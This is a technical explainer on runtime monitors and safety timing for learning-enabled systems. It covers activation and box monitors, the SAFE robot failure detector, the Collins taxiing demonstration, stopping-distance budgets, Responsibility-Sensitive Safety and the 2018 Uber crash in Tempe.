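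*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early monitor of this kind. It stores which neurons in a layer are on or off for each training image, and raises an alarm when a new image produces a pattern too different from every pattern stored for the predicted class. In a test on German traffic signs, the monitor raised no alarm on 95.42% of images, and 54.54% of its alarms were for signs that the network had misclassified. This high proportion of justified alarms depends on errors being fairly common. About 2.5% of the images were both misclassified and flagged, far more than would be acceptable in a safety-critical system.

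A *box* monitor stores ranges instead of patterns. Suppose that across a group of correct answers, one neuron's value stays between 0.2 and 0.9 and another's between −1 and 0.4. A new image that produces 0.5 and 0.7 falls outside the box because 0.7 is above the second neuron's range. With many neurons, the box has a range for each one, and engineers usually define a separate box for each group of similar images.

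Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that when fitting the boxes, it helps to leave out training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a few such outliers can stretch a box a long way. Leaving them out takes almost no extra effort and slightly raised the share of errors caught, from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

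### Consistency over time

When a network estimates the state of a physical system, the correct output can change only as fast as the system does. The taxiing aircraft in the earlier examples turns at up to 10 degrees per second, and its network estimates the heading every 0.2 seconds. The true heading can therefore change by at most 2 degrees between estimates, so if two consecutive estimates differ by 10 degrees, at least one is wrong. For networks that detect objects, Dario and colleagues list similar checks for bounding boxes of implausible size, labels that flip between frames, and objects that suddenly disappear.

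These checks find erratic errors more easily than steady ones. A check for jumps would repeatedly flag a network that misreads an occasional image by 30 degrees, but would never flag one that misreads every image by 3 degrees to the left, even though the steady error is the one that steers the aircraft off the taxiway.

Comparing two outputs can expose a steady error. A taxiing aircraft that points 3 degrees off the line moves sideways by about half a metre in two seconds. If the network keeps reporting a heading of zero while its position estimate shifts by that much, at least one of the two outputs must be wrong. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* uses a more systematic method for a taxiing network. It derives assumptions about the network's behaviour that are sufficient for safety and that a monitor can check during operation.

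However, an obstacle that the network never detects produces no inconsistency, because a long series of images labelled "clear road" is perfectly consistent.

### Why novelty is not error

A network can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, for 54 combinations in total. Some sets contained objects from new classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained *adversarial attacks*, which are slight changes designed to make a network fail.

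They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Images from new classes are the easiest case, because the network always misclassifies them. Even so, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median experiment. It missed the rest because they were on familiar images, which it accepts by design. It missed a larger share of errors in experiments with altered images and adversarial attacks.

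The share of errors a novelty detector misses also depends on how common novel images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every novel one, and a perfect detector flags all the novel images and none of the familiar ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, the detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 novel ones, it catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. A vehicle that spends nearly all its time in familiar conditions is closer to the second case, so even a perfect novelty detector could miss most of its network's errors.

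Rejecting every unfamiliar input is wasteful too. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of images by a factor of two, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error it stopped. It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as novel.

The researchers then compared six real monitors and found that those that detected novelty best did not always detect errors best. They recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. Their experiments used small benchmark images and networks from before 2022, but Li and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2025 with larger models. An assessor who receives a novelty score as evidence should therefore ask for the monitor's results on the network's mistakes.

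### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues, a team that includes three researchers from the 2022 study, ran such a test in 2026. Their network draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong unless the predicted box closely matched the true one, and by this standard about 20% of the answers were wrong.

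They then added three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the stated operating conditions, one checked the four image properties described above, and one was a box monitor on the network's activations. The results below follow from the paper's figures:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
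| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues found that the three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, and they emphasise that the monitors complement each other. But the monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The images that passed all three monitors were only slightly more reliable than the unmonitored ones. Of the three, only the activation monitor did clearly better than chance.

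The monitors also rejected correct answers on 31% of all the images, and the researchers conclude that the resulting availability is too low for a safety-critical system. However, the first monitor is meant to enforce the operating conditions, not to predict errors, and there may be good reasons to reject an image taken outside those conditions even if the network's answer is correct.

A second experiment used deliberately degraded images. At the mildest level of added noise, the image-property monitor rejected nearly every image, including the two-thirds the network got right. But at a medium level of frosted blur, the network got 39% of images wrong and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors, presumably because that blur left the four properties mostly within their limits.

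The activation monitor did badly on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught about one in seventeen of those errors. The monitor checks activity inside the same network that the noise disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the input first and using the activation monitor on the inputs that pass.

These results come from a small network and simple monitors, and better versions of both should do better. They still show why engineers should calculate the error rate on the accepted images, which fell only from 20.2% to 17.7% even though a monitor caught half the errors.

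### Failure detectors for robots

Robots that run vision-language-action models are harder to monitor because they are often given new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models typically succeed 80 to 90% of the time on tasks from their training but 30 to 60% of the time on new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would rule out using the robot for new tasks.

*SAFE* is also the name of the detector that the paper introduces. It learns from examples of failure as well as success:

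1. Researchers run the robot on many tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They don't have to mark when a failure began.
2. At each step of a run, they record the activations in the model's last layer.
3. They train a small network, with one or two layers, to turn these activations into a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory of earlier steps.
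4. They use conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that changes over the course of a run.
5. In operation, the detector raises the alarm when the score crosses the threshold, and the robot stops or a human takes over.

The idea is that failures on different tasks look alike inside the model. In one example, the activations moved into a region associated with failure when the robot dropped a pot.

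The researchers tested SAFE on several models in simulation. The table gives the probability that a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, so 50% is guessing:

| Method | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty (best version) | 56% | 62% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% |
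| Consistency of successive plans, one sample | 74% | 74% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82% | 77% |
| SAFE-MLP | 81% | 78% |

The comparison is approximate because the uncertainty and plan-consistency methods did not apply to every model. Other methods beat SAFE on new tasks in two of the four simulated settings, but SAFE was more dependable across settings. In one setting, the Mahalanobis distance method's score fell from 88% on the training tasks to 53% on new ones, while SAFE-MLP's fell only from 90% to 85%.

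SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each step, while sampling ten actions instead of one made one of the models 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. In tests on a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, SAFE-MLP again did best.

A score of 78% means that in more than one in five pairs, the successful run looks worse than the failed one. The conformal threshold limits how often SAFE interrupts successful runs, but not how many failures it misses. That limit depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, which came from familiar tasks.

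The paper measures detection time as a fraction of the run, counting a missed failure as a detection at the end. It compares these times with the times when people judged that a failure had occurred, and finds that SAFE can raise the alarm early in a run, potentially before the failure. In the illustrated failures on the real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. An alarm after a slip can stop the robot from continuing with an empty hand, but it cannot prevent the drop.

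Engineers need the lead time between alarm and failure in seconds. In an illustrative 30-second run that fails halfway through, an alarm at 40% of the run gives the robot 3 seconds to respond. In a 10-second run, the same fractions give it only 1 second. Averages can also hide late alarms, so engineers should look at the shortest lead times for each type of failure.

SAFE partly avoids the difficulty that Li and colleagues identified, because its training data show which features go with failure. But it requires collecting examples of failures. That is practical for a robot arm that drops pots, but much less so for a car that misses pedestrians, where most examples would have to come from simulation.

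### When bad frames are rare

Even a monitor with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of the frames on which a network is wrong and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and that one frame in 10,000 is bad (all figures in this example are illustrative). In a million frames:

- 100 frames are bad, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- 999,900 frames are good, and the monitor raises a false alarm on about 9,999 of them.

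Only 95 of 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, are true. At 10 frames per second, the monitor processes 36,000 frames an hour and raises about 360 false alarms, one every ten seconds. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, just under one frame in 10,000.

Requiring three alarms in a row before intervening would make false interventions rare if false alarms were independent. The chance of three in succession would then be 0.01³, or one in a million, which comes to 0.036 false interventions an hour, or one every 28 hours.

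But false alarms are not independent, because successive frames show almost the same scene. A wet patch that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably still be in view in the next. Suppose that after one false alarm, the chance of another on the next frame is 90%. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 36 clusters, averaging ten frames each. The chance that a cluster lasts at least three frames is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the vehicle intervenes needlessly about 29 times an hour. That is about 800 times the rate if false alarms were independent.

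Requiring three alarms in a row still has some value because it filters out isolated errors, which often do little harm. As calculated earlier, a single misread image turns the taxiing aircraft by only 2 degrees. But waiting for the extra frames uses up time that the countermeasure may need.

Requiring two different monitors to agree has the same weakness. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their mistakes are independent, both raise a false alarm on the same frame once in 10,000 frames, or 3.6 times an hour. Together they detect only about 90% of bad frames. If both are sensitive to fog, their false alarms will coincide on foggy days, and the combined false-alarm rate will be far higher than calculated.

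Engineers should therefore count false interventions per hour on long, continuous recordings, with the confirmation rule in place, because a test on shuffled images cannot show how alarms cluster over time. If the rate is still too high, they can let the monitor slow the vehicle but not stop it.

### The Collins taxiing demonstration

Comparing the network with a different sensor or algorithm provides stronger evidence, because it can reveal an error that looks normal from inside the network. Collins Aerospace demonstrated this in 2020 on Boeing's camera-based taxiing system. It used four monitors, three of which estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

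- The GPS monitor added up velocity measurements from satellite navigation to track the aircraft's position.
- The computer-vision monitor found the centreline in the camera image by conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor tracked the position from measured accelerations.
- The confidence monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data.

Errors build up in the GPS and inertial estimates. A steady velocity error of 0.02 metres per second shifts the GPS estimate by 1.2 metres in a minute. The inertial estimate is worse because acceleration is integrated twice to get position, so a steady error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts it by 2 metres in 20 seconds. These figures are illustrative.

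Collins therefore used a *monitor selector*, which chose the monitor with the smallest estimated error, instead of having the monitors vote. The selector normally used GPS and switched to computer vision if GPS was unavailable or had the larger error. The vision estimate also reset the GPS position, which removed the accumulated drift. The inertial monitor took over only if both others were unavailable, starting from the best estimate either had produced.

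Selection keeps the system running when one sensor fails, but it relies on each monitor's estimate of its own error. If the vision monitor mistook the pavement's edge for the centreline and reset the GPS position, both monitors would then report the same wrong position. A vote would at least have shown a disagreement before the reset.

A second component, the *contingency manager*, used the selected estimate to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The choice depended on where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest if halted. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. To use illustrative figures again, an aircraft that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. If it is pointing 5 degrees outward, it drifts 1.1 metres sideways in that distance.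 From half the speed, it needs about 3 metres to stop and drifts less than 0.3 metres.

Collins used the confidence monitor to decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. This is a sensible use for a novelty check, because if the check is wrong, the position monitors can still detect when the aircraft drifts again.

For the tests, Collins Aerospace used networks that were deliberately trained poorly. One had learned only from morning images and ran at 4 p.m., and another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases, and Collins concluded that the design could keep the system safe despite defects in the network.

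The demonstration shows that the arrangement can work, but it consists of individual before-and-after runs in which the researchers chose the defect. It doesn't measure how often the monitors would miss a dangerous drift or stop the aircraft for no reason. The computer-vision monitor also depended on a camera image, so a dirty lens could affect both the monitor and the network at once.

### Can a monitor be simpler than the network?

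Collins asked in its own presentation whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. If they can't, adding these components only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitors and backups.

The monitor selector and the contingency manager are clearly simpler than the network. Collins generated both from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct, which nobody could do for the network. But the proofs only cover what the logic does with the estimates it receives, so the system also needs good enough estimates.

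The GPS monitor can be simple because it uses satellite measurements and a runway database, which the network lacks, so it doesn't have to recognise painted lines. The vision monitor has no such extra information. It uses conventional edge detection, which engineers can trace and test more easily than a network, but which may fail on worn paint or wet pavement. If edge detection worked everywhere the network does, engineers could steer with it and leave the network out.

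A monitor can also be simpler because its task is easier. A car has to identify what lies ahead and predict how it will move in order to steer well, but the decision to brake may depend only on whether something solid is within its stopping distance. A laser scanner or radar can help detect this without identifying the object. The monitor still has to distinguish an obstacle from an overhead bridge or a truck's spray, and it will sometimes brake for a harmless object.

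Autoencoders, ensembles and detectors like SAFE do not pass Collins' test in the same way. SAFE's network has only one or two layers, but its input comes from the activations of a very large model, and nobody can write a specification for what those activations should be. Engineers can measure how well such a monitor works, but they cannot trace either the monitor or the model it checks to requirements. The monitor can reduce failures, but it does not provide the verified protection that the rest of the design needs.

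For some tasks, no simpler check is available. A monitor that makes sure a car stops for a school bus has to recognise the bus and detect whether its lights are flashing, which is the same problem the driving system has to solve. A timetable can show where to expect a bus, but not whether its lights are on. The monitor would need either a second detector as capable as the first or a signal sent from the bus to the car.

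## Checking that the countermeasure acts in time

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the countermeasure to work. The time budget starts when a departure starts, for example when an obstacle comes into view and the car has to stop for it. It ends at the last moment at which the countermeasure can still keep the system inside the required envelope. Everything the system does in between has to fit:

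sensing + detection + confirmation + decision + switching + actuation ≤ time budget

Engineers have to use the longest value each delay can take, because a system whose average delay only just fits the budget will be late about half the time.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared. Its camera takes ten images a second. With illustrative figures, the delays are:

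| Delay | Longest time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle appears just after an image, so the car waits for the next one | 100 ms | 1.0 m |
| The camera captures and transmits the image | 50 ms | 0.5 m |
| The network processes it | 100 ms | 1.0 m |
| Two more images confirm the detection | 200 ms | 2.0 m |
| The decision module switches to the backup controller | 20 ms | 0.2 m |
| Brake pressure builds up | 200 ms | 2.0 m |
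| Total | 670 ms | 6.7 m |

Braking itself takes 10 metres, so the car needs 16.7 metres in all. In general, a car with speed v, total delay t and braking a needs

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

If a parked van hides the obstacle until it is 15 metres away, the time budget is (15 − 10)/10, or 0.5 seconds, and the test fails by 0.17 seconds. The car has 8.3 metres left when the brakes take hold, and it hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second. Setting d to 15 and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop in time, about 9.3 metres per second.

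An engineer who timed only the software would measure 120 milliseconds for the network and the decision module, less than a fifth of the total. The wait for the next image is particularly easy to miss because bench tests usually start the clock when an image arrives. The table's allowance for the brakes is slightly conservative, since it counts all 200 milliseconds of the build-up in braking force as time without braking. If the force rises steadily over that time, the car needs about a metre less.

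The delay accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed. At 5 metres per second, the car covers 3.4 metres during the delay and 2.5 metres while braking. At 20 metres per second, it covers 13.4 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking. Faster detection therefore helps a slow warehouse robot proportionally more than a car on a fast road. For the car, better brakes or a lower speed save more distance.

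### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, contains a similar test. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains its terms. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the time from a fault to the resulting hazardous event. It must be longer than the *fault handling time interval*, which is the time the system takes to detect the fault and reach a safe state. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies this test to a car that switches to a fallback channel, and requires every step of the switch to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.

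The fault-tolerant interval ends when the hazardous event occurs, but the time budget ends earlier, when the event becomes unavoidable. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, will hit it in 2 seconds if it doesn't brake. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so the time budget is only 1 second. If braking starts after 1.5 seconds, the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, even though the delay is shorter than the 2-second interval.

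Counting the time until the car has stopped can produce the opposite mistake. With a delay of 670 milliseconds, the car stops 2.67 seconds after the obstacle appears. That is longer than the 2 seconds the car would take to reach the obstacle without braking, but it still stops 3.3 metres short because braking slows its approach. For a moving vehicle, it is safer to compare distances than times.

Learned components can also cause an accident when nothing has failed in the standard's sense. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when everything is working. A network that misses an obstacle on working hardware may produce no fault to detect. Engineers should therefore start timing when the network's output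 first breaks its contract.

How the vehicle's computers are arranged also affects the delay. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that latency grows when a function is spread over many components, and that a single central computer creates a single point of failure. Running a runtime guard on a separate computer is probably worth some extra latency, since the guard has to keep working when the main computer fails.

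### How long the software can take

The *worst-case execution time* of a program is the longest it can take on a given computer for any permitted input. Engineers add the longest time that other programs can keep it waiting. They can often prove an upper limit for a short formula on a simple processor, but for most of the software in a learned system they only have measurements, and the longest measured time may not be the longest possible.

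Musau's dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), shows how large the difference between average and maximum calculation times can be. Musau ran a decision module on a one-tenth-scale race car. At each step, the module calculated where the car could be over the next second and handed control to a simpler controller if that region touched an obstacle or a wall. The module relied on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that spreads a robot's software over many communicating programs. Because ROS is dynamic and distributed, Musau judged a worst case too difficult to derive and reported the longest observed times instead. The car also ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee deadlines, so some calculations could finish late.

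With an allowance of 10 milliseconds, the module's calculation took about 5 milliseconds on average, but in one configuration the longest calculation in each run averaged 24 milliseconds. Fewer than 2% of the calculations exceeded the allowance, but at twenty calculations a second, 2% would mean one late result every two and a half seconds. This car could tolerate some lateness, because a result that takes 24 milliseconds still arrives within its 50-millisecond control period.

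Allowing more time for a calculation does not reliably prevent it from finishing late when other programs share the processor. On the computer that ran the simulations, raising the allowance from 10 to 25 milliseconds increased the share of late calculations from under 1% to as much as 4.7%, because other programs had more opportunity to interrupt. On the real car, where Musau had moved the learned controllers to a separate computer, the longer allowance reduced the share to under 0.1%.

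*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that, for driving software, a fixed worst-case running time is too pessimistic and an average is unsafe. It recommends a probabilistic limit, which states how often the program may exceed a given time. For example, if a check runs 20 times a second and exceeds 20 milliseconds in at most one of every million runs, it will be late at most about once every 14 hours of driving on average.

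The system must stay safe despite that late check, so the paper also requires the software to detect a likely missed deadline while the program is still running, early enough to start a fail-safe manoeuvre. The enforcer that makes a drone hover when its safety check runs late works similarly.

Braking logic that starts only when both the laser scanner and the radar have reported will wait forever if a cable breaks. *Maxwait* (2026) gives an emergency-braking example in which a timer starts the logic instead. The logic uses whatever readings have arrived within a fixed maximum wait, and can run a fault handler if one is missing. The limit on waiting holds even if the whole network fails, as long as the local computer keeps running.

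### Putting the response time inside the envelope

Engineers can also include the delay in the required envelope itself. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced, does this for one car following another. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + a_accel·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel. Afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car may brake at up to b_max from the start.

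The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which adds to the available room.

For the car in the example, ρ is 0.67 seconds. Suppose a_accel has an illustrative value of 2 metres per second squared. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero and the other terms are 6.7, 0.4 and 12.9 metres, so the safe gap is 20 metres. This is 3.3 metres more than before, because the earlier calculation assumed the car would hold its speed during the delay. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap falls to about 13.8 metres.

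When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous. The rear car may then do anything within the acceleration limit for up to ρ seconds. After that, it must brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The 2017 paper proves that a car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later paper on the logic of the rule, points out that no real car could comply if the rule allowed no response time.

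A learned controller may do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than a_accel. Engineers can enforce that with a simple throttle limit, so they don't need to predict what the controller will do in that time.

The proof holds only if the delay never exceeds ρ. If the delay is 0.97 seconds, the car needs 24.9 metres, so a gap of 20 metres is not enough. A network that fails to detect the vehicle ahead delays the response indefinitely. The 2017 paper deals with sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent systems that can detect each object. The proof also doesn't cover an obstacle that first appears at 15 metres, because the situation is already dangerous when the car sees it. The rule therefore comes with a principle about taking care where visibility is limited.

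### A robot that had to look 15 steps ahead

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ahead a decision module has to look, using a real wheeled robot for delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path.

Every 50 milliseconds, the decision module applied Sha's test, checking whether a backup controller could still recover from the predicted state. The researchers varied the length of the prediction, counted in steps of 50 milliseconds, and created departures by reversing the primary controller's steering. The table gives the largest distance from the path in each setting:

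| Prediction | Ideal simulation | Realistic simulation, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the ideal simulation, the robot moved exactly as the decision module's model predicted, and one step was enough in all 4,000 runs. The realistic simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, and required ten steps. On the real robot, ten steps were enough with either of two backup controllers alone, but when the module could switch between them, the robot left the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, and only 15 steps kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

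The extra steps compensate for what the model leaves out. The researchers say a better model should include wheel slip, actuator latency and acceleration limits. In Musau's simulations, the race car collided in 93 of 1,440 runs. More than half of those collisions happened at the highest speed, and a longer prediction eliminated the high-speed collisions in later tests.

Fifteen steps take 750 milliseconds, while the decision module itself took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. A faster processor would therefore have made almost no difference. But with the longer prediction, the backup controller takes over earlier and the primary controller has less freedom.

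At 15 steps, the real robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. If the interventions are independent, this rules out failure rates above about 4% with 95% confidence. The longest computation time comes from a sample of 81,749 cycles, or 68 minutes of operation, and Jäger and colleagues don't present it as a proven worst case. It is almost 150 times the average, and they call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap. The data can't rule out two or three longer delays an hour at the same 95% confidence level.

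In a final test, a network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an outdoor course three times. The prediction was set to 12 steps, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. But 12 steps is between a setting that failed and one that worked, and each run had only about one intervention, so an assessor should ask for 15 steps.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

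| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s before | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 s before | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s before | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency |
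| 0.2 s before | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s before | The human operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's previous positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, usually a stationary one, and never detected that she was crossing the road.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of how quickly the system had to start braking. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the system therefore had to start braking within about 3.4 seconds of first detecting her, but it took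 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency.

The software then deliberately waited for another second. Uber called this *action suppression*, and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. When the wait began, about 22 metres remained. The police estimated that the car could physically brake at about 9 metres per second squared there, which takes almost 21 metres. Even at full braking, the car had less than 0.1 seconds left in which to start braking and still stop in time.

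Removing the action suppression would not have been enough to prevent the collision within the software's own braking limits, although the suppression has received much of the blame. The system had already used up the available time during detection, while its sensors were reporting no failures. After the suppression, the software also did not brake hard, because its designers had allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision. Uber later changed this. A system should still brake when it is too late to prevent a collision, because braking can make the collision less severe.

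### Human takeover

Uber's main countermeasure in an emergency was the operator. She had been looking down and looked up about 1 second before impact. She turned the wheel about a second later and braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up, enough time for a car at 19 metres per second to travel more than 32 metres. The software gave no alert when the suppression began, so the audible warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

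This example covers one person in one emergency, and takeover times vary widely with what the driver is doing, so rules for handovers allow much longer. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins its own fallback manoeuvre. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in that time. A 10-second handover works for the end of a mapped area, because the car can alert the driver in advance, but not for an obstacle that appears 15 metres ahead.

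### Slow bodies and slow reasoning

A countermeasure in an insulin pump has many minutes to take effect, but its delays are just as long. Basal-IQ, a pump feature that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018, suspends insulin when it predicts that the wearer's glucose will fall below 80 milligrams per decilitre within 30 minutes.

The insulin pump has to predict glucose well ahead because its readings arrive late and suspending delivery takes time to have an effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor reports every 5 minutes, its readings lag 10 minutes behind the blood, and the pump waits for one more reading as confirmation. The delay is then up to 20 minutes, so even a full second of computing time is negligible. Glucose falling by 1.5 milligrams per decilitre each minute drops by 30 in that time. Insulin already in the body also keeps working for hours after delivery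 is suspended, so the pump can make a dangerous low less likely or less severe but cannot always prevent one.

A language model can reason too slowly for a fast-moving robot. Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore divide the work into two stages. A fast detector converts each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with examples from normal operation. If the observation looks unusual, a larger model considers whether the robot should continue or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing somewhere else. Until the answer is due, the planner permits only movements that keep those fallbacks available.

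Suppose a drone flies at 8 metres per second and the larger model takes up to 3 seconds to answer. The drone can cover 24 metres in that time. If it would lose its last safe landing site after 20 metres, the planner has to slow or turn the drone so that a safe site stays within reach until the model answers.

The method requires a firm limit on how long the slow model takes to answer, and a model on a remote server may not have one. Engineers therefore have to choose a default fallback for when no answer arrives. The slow model also starts only if the fast detector finds something unusual, so it may miss the many neural network errors that occur on familiar inputs.

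### Commands that go stale

When decisions are slow, a correct one can also become wrong before the machine carries it out. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station where a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor. The model takes about a second, and a person may then have to confirm the command. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command that reaches the controller is well formed and passed every check at the time of the decision, but someone may now have their hands in the machine.

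Checking again just before sending a command can still miss a change in the line's state. D'Agati and colleagues tested this with a software controller that read its commands every 10 milliseconds, pausing the line shortly after submitting each restart command. A gateway rechecked each command against a copy of the line's state, but 567 of 1,100 commands still took effect on a paused line. The copy lagged slightly behind the controller, and a pause could also arrive between the recheck and the restart. The recheck was most likely to miss pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission on the main test system, and more than 100 milliseconds after submission on a slower connection.

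When the controller itself checked the line's state in the same cycle that it would act, none of the 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line. A faster check outside the controller would reduce the delay between checking and acting but could not eliminate it.

The controller's check still missed one case. If the operator paused the line and resumed it before the command arrived, the controller found a running line and restarted the conveyor in 285 of 1,000 trials, although the situation might have changed during the pause. The researchers then gave the line's state a version number that increases with every change. Each command includes the version number of the state that the planner relied on, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed. With this check, no command got through in this case.

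The version number must cover only what the command depends on. Changes in unrelated readings blocked between 37% and 100% of valid commands when one number covered everything the controller knew, but none when the line's state had its own number.

The researchers tested software prototypes and timed the pauses to cause trouble, so their figure of half of all commands does not predict the rate in a factory. They also state that their system checks whether a command's assumptions still hold, not whether the movement is physically safe.

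D'Agati and colleagues let supervisory stops through without these checks because refusing a doubtful stop isn't safe, whereas refusing a doubtful restart is. Each stop also cancels earlier commands for the same machine that are still waiting. In one test, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop without this cancellation, and none did with it.

If a safety filter checks a braking command against a position that is 150 milliseconds old, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 1.5 metres closer to the obstacle than the filter calculates. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore lists the age of the data as a separate timing requirement, along with the time difference between readings the software combines from different sensors. The filter should receive a timestamp with every reading and calculate where the car will be when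 the brakes respond.

### When the test fails

The car that sees 15 metres and needs 16.7 has several ways to pass. The table applies some of them one at a time, with the same illustrative figures:

| Change | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 m | Fails |
| Confirm with one more image instead of two | 15.7 m | Fails |
| Take twenty images a second | 15.2 m | Fails |
| Start building brake pressure at the first detection | 14.7 m | Passes |
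| Drive at 9.3 m/s | 14.9 m | Passes |

*Slowing down* is usually the first remedy to try. It shortens both parts of the distance, needs no new equipment, and here means driving only 7% slower. It may not be acceptable where other traffic is much faster.

*Seeing further* increases the time available. A higher camera might see over the parked van, and each extra metre of view gives this car another 0.1 seconds. But a longer-range sensor does not help if the van still blocks its view.

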